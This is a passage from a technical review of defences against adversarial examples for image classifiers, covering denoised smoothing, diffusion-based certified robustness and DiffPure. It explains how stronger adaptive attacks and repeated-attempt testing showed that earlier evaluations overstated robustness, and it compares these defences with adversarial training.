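| Momentum | 68.8% | 84.0% |
| Iterated FGSM | 73.3% | 83.9% |

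Retraining added between 8 and 15 points. The denoiser alone did much better than Liao's pixel guided denoiser did under oblivious attacks on ImageNet, but CIFAR-10 has far smaller images and only ten classes. The denoiser was also trained to remove perturbations three times as large as those in the test.

Pramanick and colleagues compare their method with adversarial training and four other defences. One of these, the "HFG Denoiser", is a feature-guided network from 2022 that is easy to mistake for HGD because the paper's introduction uses a similar name for Liao's method. The comparison table repeats the ordinary classifier's clean accuracy for every defence, so it does not show how much the denoiser and the retraining reduce accuracy on unaltered images.

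*Trans-defense* reports no attacks that compute gradients through the denoiser. The wavelet transform is linear and the transformer layers are differentiable, so the attack that broke HGD in 2018 would apply unchanged. Retraining the classifier on a wider set of images might make that attack harder, but the paper doesn't test this.

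## Denoisers combined with random noise (2020–2026)

HGD and its deterministic successors learned from examples of attacks, so an attacker could look for perturbations unlike those examples. *Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) gave the denoiser the easier task of removing only the random noise that the system itself adds to every image, attacked or not. The developer chooses the strength of this noise and can generate as much as training requires.

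A statistical argument about the added noise bounds how much an adversarial perturbation can change the result, so the denoiser does not need to find the perturbation.

### A guarantee within a small radius

The argument comes from randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common label. With a denoiser D in front of a classifier f, the smoothed classifier is

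$$g(x) = \arg\max_{c}\; P\big[f(D(x+\delta)) = c\big], \qquad \delta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

Here δ is Gaussian noise and σ is its standard deviation, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. Suppose the most common label has probability p_A and the runner-up has probability p_B. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 that g keeps its label under every perturbation whose Euclidean (L2) length is less than

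$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, because 90% of the area under the curve lies to the left of the point 1.28 standard deviations above the mean. If σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the certified radius R is 0.125 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.32.

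A perturbation of length r shifts every noisy copy by r. In the worst case, this lowers the leading label's probability from Φ(1.28) to Φ(1.28 − r/σ). At r = 0.32, this probability falls to 0.5 and the runner-up ties with the leading label. No shorter perturbation can cause a tie, even if the attacker knows the denoiser's weights.

The certified radius of 0.32 is small compared with the attacks used on HGD. Changing every value in a 224 × 224 colour photograph by ε = 4 gives a perturbation of length about 6.1. The certificate does cover a change of up to about 80, on the 0–255 scale, in a single pixel value.

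Nobody can compute p_A and p_B exactly for a deep network, so Salman and colleagues estimated them from 10,000 noisy copies of each image, with a 0.1% chance that a certificate was wrong. Sampling also caps the certified radius at about 0.80 for σ = 0.25, even if all 10,000 copies receive the same label. Stronger noise raises this cap but makes the image harder to classify.

### Pixel loss or classifier loss

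Certified accuracy is the share of images that the system labels correctly with a certified radius at least as large as the stated one. An ordinary ImageNet ResNet-50 has a certified accuracy of only 4% at radius 0.5, because it classifies noisy photographs badly. Cohen's team solved this by training the classifier on noisy images. Salman's team left the classifier unchanged and compared two losses for training a denoiser:

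$$L_{\text{pixels}} = \mathbb{E}\,\|D(x+\delta) - x\|_2^2$$

$$L_{\text{stability}} = \mathbb{E}\;\ell_{\text{CE}}\big(F(D(x+\delta)),\, f(x)\big)$$

F gives the classifier's probabilities for each class, f(x) is the label it predicts for the clean image, and ℓ_CE is the cross-entropy loss. The stability loss resembles LGD's, but it trains the denoiser to preserve only the predicted label rather than every logit. Replacing f(x) with the true label made little difference.

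Denoisers trained with the stability loss generally achieved higher certified accuracy than those trained with the pixel loss. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25, training from scratch with the stability loss worked better than using the pixel loss alone or starting with the pixel loss and then switching. On ImageNet, training from scratch with the stability loss required too much computation, so Salman and colleagues used it to fine-tune pixel-trained denoisers instead. This improved certified accuracy for all three ResNets they tested. The pixel loss gave better results in one CIFAR-10 setting, at small radii with σ = 0.5 and a classifier that had not been used to train the denoiser.

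The stability-trained denoisers left strange artefacts in the images, so the mismatch Liao's team found between clean pixels and correct labels also occurs with random noise.

The table gives the best certified accuracies for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10.

| Method | ImageNet, radius 0.25 | ImageNet, radius 0.5 | ImageNet, radius 1.0 | CIFAR-10, radius 0.25 | CIFAR-10, radius 0.5 |
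|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No denoiser | 32% | 4% | 0% | 7% | 3% |
| Denoiser trained with other classifiers | 48% | 31% | 12% | 45% | 20% |
| Denoiser trained with the protected classifier | 50% | 33% | 14% | 56% | 41% |
| Classifier retrained on noisy images | 62% | 52% | 39% | 59% | 45% |

The denoiser nearly matched the retrained classifier on CIFAR-10 but fell well behind on ImageNet. It also reduced accuracy on unattacked photographs. The ImageNet system with 33% certified accuracy at radius 0.5 classified 60% of them correctly, compared with about 76% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

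A denoiser trained only on the stability loss had to be trained with 14 different classifiers to work well with a new one. When the denoiser was first trained on a pixel loss, one classifier was enough, which is consistent with the role of the pixel loss in JATP.

Salman and colleagues also put their denoisers in front of commercial image-recognition services from Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Clarifai, whose models they could only query. The denoisers raised certified accuracy on all four, but the test used only 100 photographs, with 100 noisy copies of each.

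### Diffusion models as ready-made denoisers

Salman's method requires a separate denoiser for each noise level. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, replaced these denoisers with a public diffusion model, a type of image generator that learns by removing noise. During training, the developer mixes a clean image x with random noise:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\;\epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

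As time t increases, α_t falls from near 1 to near 0, so the image gradually disappears. The network learns to estimate the clean image at every noise level. To generate a new image, it starts from pure noise and works backwards in many steps. At each step, it estimates the clean image, blends this estimate with the current noisy image and adds slightly weaker fresh noise.

Carlini and colleagues added the noise that randomised smoothing requires, found the time t at which (1 − α_t)/α_t equals σ², and scaled the image to match. They then ran the diffusion model once and passed its estimate of the clean image to an ordinary classifier. They trained nothing for their main ImageNet results:

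| L2 radius | Denoised smoothing (2020) | Best earlier method of any kind | Diffusion model, one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33.0% | 57.0% | 71.1% |
| 1.0 | 14.0% | 44.6% | 54.3% |
| 1.5 | 6.0% | 39.8% | 38.1% |
| 2.0 | Not reported | 30.4% | 29.5% |
| 3.0 | Not reported | 23.4% | 13.1% |

The paper claims the best results up to radius 2, but an earlier method is slightly ahead at 1.5 and 2.0 in its own comparison. Part of the gain over Salman's denoisers comes from a better classifier. Carlini's team used a large transformer trained on extra data, with 88.6% clean accuracy, whereas Salman's team used a ResNet-50.

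On CIFAR-10, they also tried a smaller classifier without extra data, which lowered certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 63.0% to 55.7%. This was still well above the earlier denoisers' 41%, so the diffusion model itself probably accounts for much of the improvement.

Training a denoiser on many noise levels seems to help even when it is used at only one. Carlini and colleagues trained one CIFAR-10 diffusion model only on noise with σ = 0.5 and another on the full range. A classifier labelled 60.1% of images correctly after the first model removed noise of σ = 0.5, and 72.3% after the second did.

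The usual random multi-step process gave worse results than a single step. Its pictures were sharper but contained invented details, some of which belonged to another class, while the single step's pictures were blurry but mostly faithful. The fresh noise that the multi-step process adds may be the cause, because a multi-step method that added none beat the single step on CIFAR-10.

Denoised images still differ from the clean ones the classifier trained on. Carlini's team raised the smaller CIFAR-10 classifier's certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 55.7% to 63.8% by fine-tuning it on denoised images. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) addresses the same mismatch. *DiffSmooth* (2023) adds a second, local smoothing step after the diffusion model and reports higher certified accuracy than eight other methods.

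### DiffPure and its first results

A month before Carlini's paper, *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced DiffPure, which uses a diffusion model but does not certify robustness. DiffPure adds noise to the incoming image up to a chosen time t*, then removes the noise through the usual sequence of small random steps. It needs no attack examples and no changes to the classifier.

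On CIFAR-10, the team set t* at 0.1, where 1 means almost pure noise. Under the standard noise schedule, the added noise then has a standard deviation of about 43 on the 0–255 scale, while the perturbation is at most 8. More noise hides the perturbation better but also destroys more of the picture, so accuracy under attack rises with t* and then falls.

Nie and colleagues proved that adding noise brings the overall distributions of clean and adversarial images closer together, but this does not guarantee that DiffPure removes any particular perturbation. Their separate bound on the distance between the purified and clean images includes the perturbation's full length plus terms that grow with the noise, so it is smallest when DiffPure adds no noise and leaves the image unchanged.

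DiffPure with a Wide-ResNet-28-10 scored 70.6% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, compared with 65.2% for the best adversarially trained network of that size without extra data. On ImageNet at ε = 4, it scored 40.9% with a ResNet-50, compared with 37.9% for adversarial training. It also kept 55.0% accuracy against the geometric attack stAdv on CIFAR-10, although it had never trained on attacks. The attacks used gradients through the diffusion model, so DiffPure appeared to withstand the kind of attack that broke HGD.

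### Why the early tests overstated robustness

An adaptive attack on DiffPure has to compute gradients back through every denoising step, and storing the intermediate results takes a lot of memory. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) reports that five steps of a 2-gigabyte diffusion model can require 25 gigabytes. *DiffAttack* (2023) adds that the gradients can shrink or explode and that the defence's random output also makes attacks harder.

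Nie's team avoided the memory problem with the adjoint method, which computes the gradient by solving a second equation instead of storing every step. The gradient is exact in theory, but in practice its accuracy depends on the numerical solver. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, replaced the long process with one that removes the same total noise in fewer, larger steps. They differentiated this surrogate directly and used its gradients to attack the real defence.

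The table gives DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8 with a Wide-ResNet-28-10. Every attack averaged gradients over random runs or otherwise accounted for the defence's randomness.

| Attack | How the attacker computed gradients | DiffPure's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BPDA | Treated the purifier as if it changed nothing | 81.5% |
| Projected gradient descent | Adjoint method | 74.4% |
| AutoAttack | Adjoint method | 70.6% |
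| AutoAttack | Shorter surrogate process | 63.6% |
| Projected gradient descent | Shorter surrogate process | 46.8% |

Better gradients alone lowered accuracy under projected gradient descent by 27.5 points. AutoAttack lowered this randomised defence's accuracy much less than projected gradient descent did. *ADBM* (2024) later retested DiffPure on 512 CIFAR-10 images with full gradients and many random draws, and reported 45.8% accuracy. This is close to Lee and Kim's figure, so their shortcut seems to have worked well.

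BPDA had been the usual test for earlier purifiers. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains why it fails against diffusion purifiers. Blurring and JPEG compression leave an image almost unchanged, so an attacker loses little by ignoring them when computing the gradient. A diffusion purifier substantially changes even clean images, so ignoring it gives a poor approximation of the gradient.

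Testing with BPDA can also miss a harmful design choice. GDMP, another diffusion purifier, steers its output towards the incoming image to preserve detail. When Lee and Kim used a measure of structural similarity for this steering, clean accuracy rose from 87.7% to 93.8% and accuracy under BPDA fell by only about one point, but accuracy under the surrogate attack fell from 38.4% to 6.9%. Steering towards an adversarial image presumably preserves some of the perturbation along with the detail.

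Exact gradients have since become more practical. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) describes an attack that saves memory by running the purifier forwards without storing the full computation, then recomputing each part when the gradient reaches it. This takes extra computing time. The paper warns that without exact gradients, a defence may score highly because the test was weak.

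Purifiers that solve an optimisation problem for each image are easy to evaluate incorrectly for another reason. Their steps use gradients, so an attacker needs the gradient of a gradient. *TARO* (2026) points out that a default setting in common software discards these second-order gradients. An evaluation can therefore run without an error message while omitting part of the gradient the attack needs.

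### Random outcomes and repeated attempts

DiffPure may give different labels to the same image on different runs. Much of its measured robustness depends on this randomness. When Nie and colleagues replaced the random denoising steps with deterministic ones, accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 70.6% to 39.9%, even though clean accuracy rose slightly.

*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) tested an attacker who can treat the purifier as deterministic. It concludes that diffusion purifiers evade effective attacks mainly through randomness and cannot themselves remove adversarial perturbations. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* also found that purification rarely restores the classifier's original response and more often suppresses or redirects the perturbation. Diffusion purification therefore falls short of total denoising,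 even when the classifier's label is correct.

Attackers usually handle randomness by averaging gradients over several runs. This works if one perturbation can fool most of the runs. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, argue that this condition often fails for diffusion purifiers, because different runs require different perturbations and the gradients partly cancel. Their attack identifies a group of runs that share a weakness and concentrates on those.

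They also point out that an attacker may be able to submit the same image repeatedly. If each run has an independent 10% chance of error, ten attempts give a 65% chance of at least one error. A test that runs the defence once per image misses this risk. At ε = 8, 46.3% of the attacked CIFAR-10 images fooled DiffPure on some runs but not others.

Under the *DiffHammer* attack at ε = 4, DiffPure classified images correctly on 66.6% of runs, but it classified only 35.2% of the images correctly on every repeated run. Under ordinary projected gradient descent, the figures were 69.8% and 41.0%, so requiring a correct answer on every run lowered accuracy much more than using the stronger attack did. Without an attack, the figures were 91.0% and 76.6%, so part of the loss comes from random errors in the purification.

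The right measure depends on the application. An attacker may need only one success to pass a face-recognition login, but a service that limits attempts faces less risk. The developer can also combine several runs by majority vote, so Kassis's *DiffBreak* includes a majority-vote test.

In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) reject the idea that a diffusion model reliably moves adversarial images back towards natural ones. They argue that a gradient attack through the whole system effectively targets the diffusion model and makes it produce adversarial outputs. They report that diffusion purification "collapses" once tests account for randomness and repeated attempts.

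Attacking a purifier can take a lot of computation even when the attack succeeds. *Keep It Real* (2025) first tried using a U-net to imitate a diffusion purifier. This took about 2,000 GPU hours and failed, probably because the U-net could not reproduce the purifier's varied outputs. The second attempt targeted a weaker purifier with only nine steps and used gradients through all of them. It took two days on two A100 GPUs and reduced the purifier's estimated worst-case accuracy to 14.1% after 100 attack steps.

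### Comparison with adversarial training

Lee and Kim compared DiffPure with adversarially trained networks and with their own purifier, which adds and removes noise eight times, starting with small amounts, and combines the predictions from ten runs. The table shows the lower score where they tested against both projected gradient descent and AutoAttack, and lists the best adversarially trained model of similar size in their comparison.

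| Dataset and limit | Adversarial training | DiffPure | Lee and Kim's purifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8 | 63.4% | 46.8% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 length 0.5 | 78.8% | 79.5% | 83.6% |
| SVHN, ε = 8 | 60.9% | 34.3% | 49.7% |
| ImageNet, ε = 4 | 39.1% | 38.7% | 42.2% |

Adversarial training clearly outperforms the purifiers on CIFAR-10 and SVHN at ε = 8, the opposite of what DiffPure originally claimed for CIFAR-10. The ranking is the same for larger CIFAR-10 networks, where adversarial training scores 66.6% and Lee and Kim's purifier scores 56.9%. The purifiers do better under the L2 limit. Lee and Kim say adversarial training is better there too, but this is true only of its scores under projected gradient descent.

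On ImageNet, the purifiers score much higher on clean images, with DiffPure at 71.5% and the adversarially trained ResNet-50 at 63.9%. Their robust accuracy is less certain because the attack on them ran for only 20 steps, compared with 200 on CIFAR-10. These tests also preceded *DiffHammer* and did not count repeated attempts. The adversarially trained models date from 2022 or earlier, so the table does not show how purifiers compare with newer ones.

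Combining adversarial training with diffusion purification does not help either. Lee and Kim used better gradients in their attacks and found that a diffusion purifier made adversarially trained classifiers less robust, whereas Nie's team had reported that DiffPure made one more robust under AutoAttack. One classifier in Lee and Kim's tests scored 69.0% alone and 58.2% behind a purifier. Zhou's team had found a similar drop when they put HGD in front of robust classifiers.

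Researchers continue to develop diffusion purifiers, and some now test them more strictly. *NADD* (2026) uses a diffusion process short enough that attacks can use its full gradients, and it follows Lee and Kim's recommendation to average projected gradient descent over random runs. It rejects as unrealistic any test that hides the diffusion model's gradients from the attacker.

### The cost per image

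An adversarially trained network classifies an image in one pass, and HGD adds one pass through its denoiser. Lee and Kim's CIFAR-10 purifier takes 470 denoising steps per run, or 4,700 over its ten runs, before classification. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that even DiffPure's single run is too slow for real-time use.

Carlini and colleagues denoise each noisy copy in a single step but need many copies. Their ImageNet system takes 1.5 seconds per image on an A100 in batches of 32. A majority vote over ten copies would therefore take up to 15 seconds and would not provide a certificate.

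A certificate requires 10,000 copies. Certifying one photograph on one processor takes about four hours if the 1.5 seconds applies to each copy, or about eight minutes if it applies to a whole batch of 32. CIFAR-10 images are much smaller, and the system processes 825 copies a second, so certifying one with 100,000 copies takes about two minutes.
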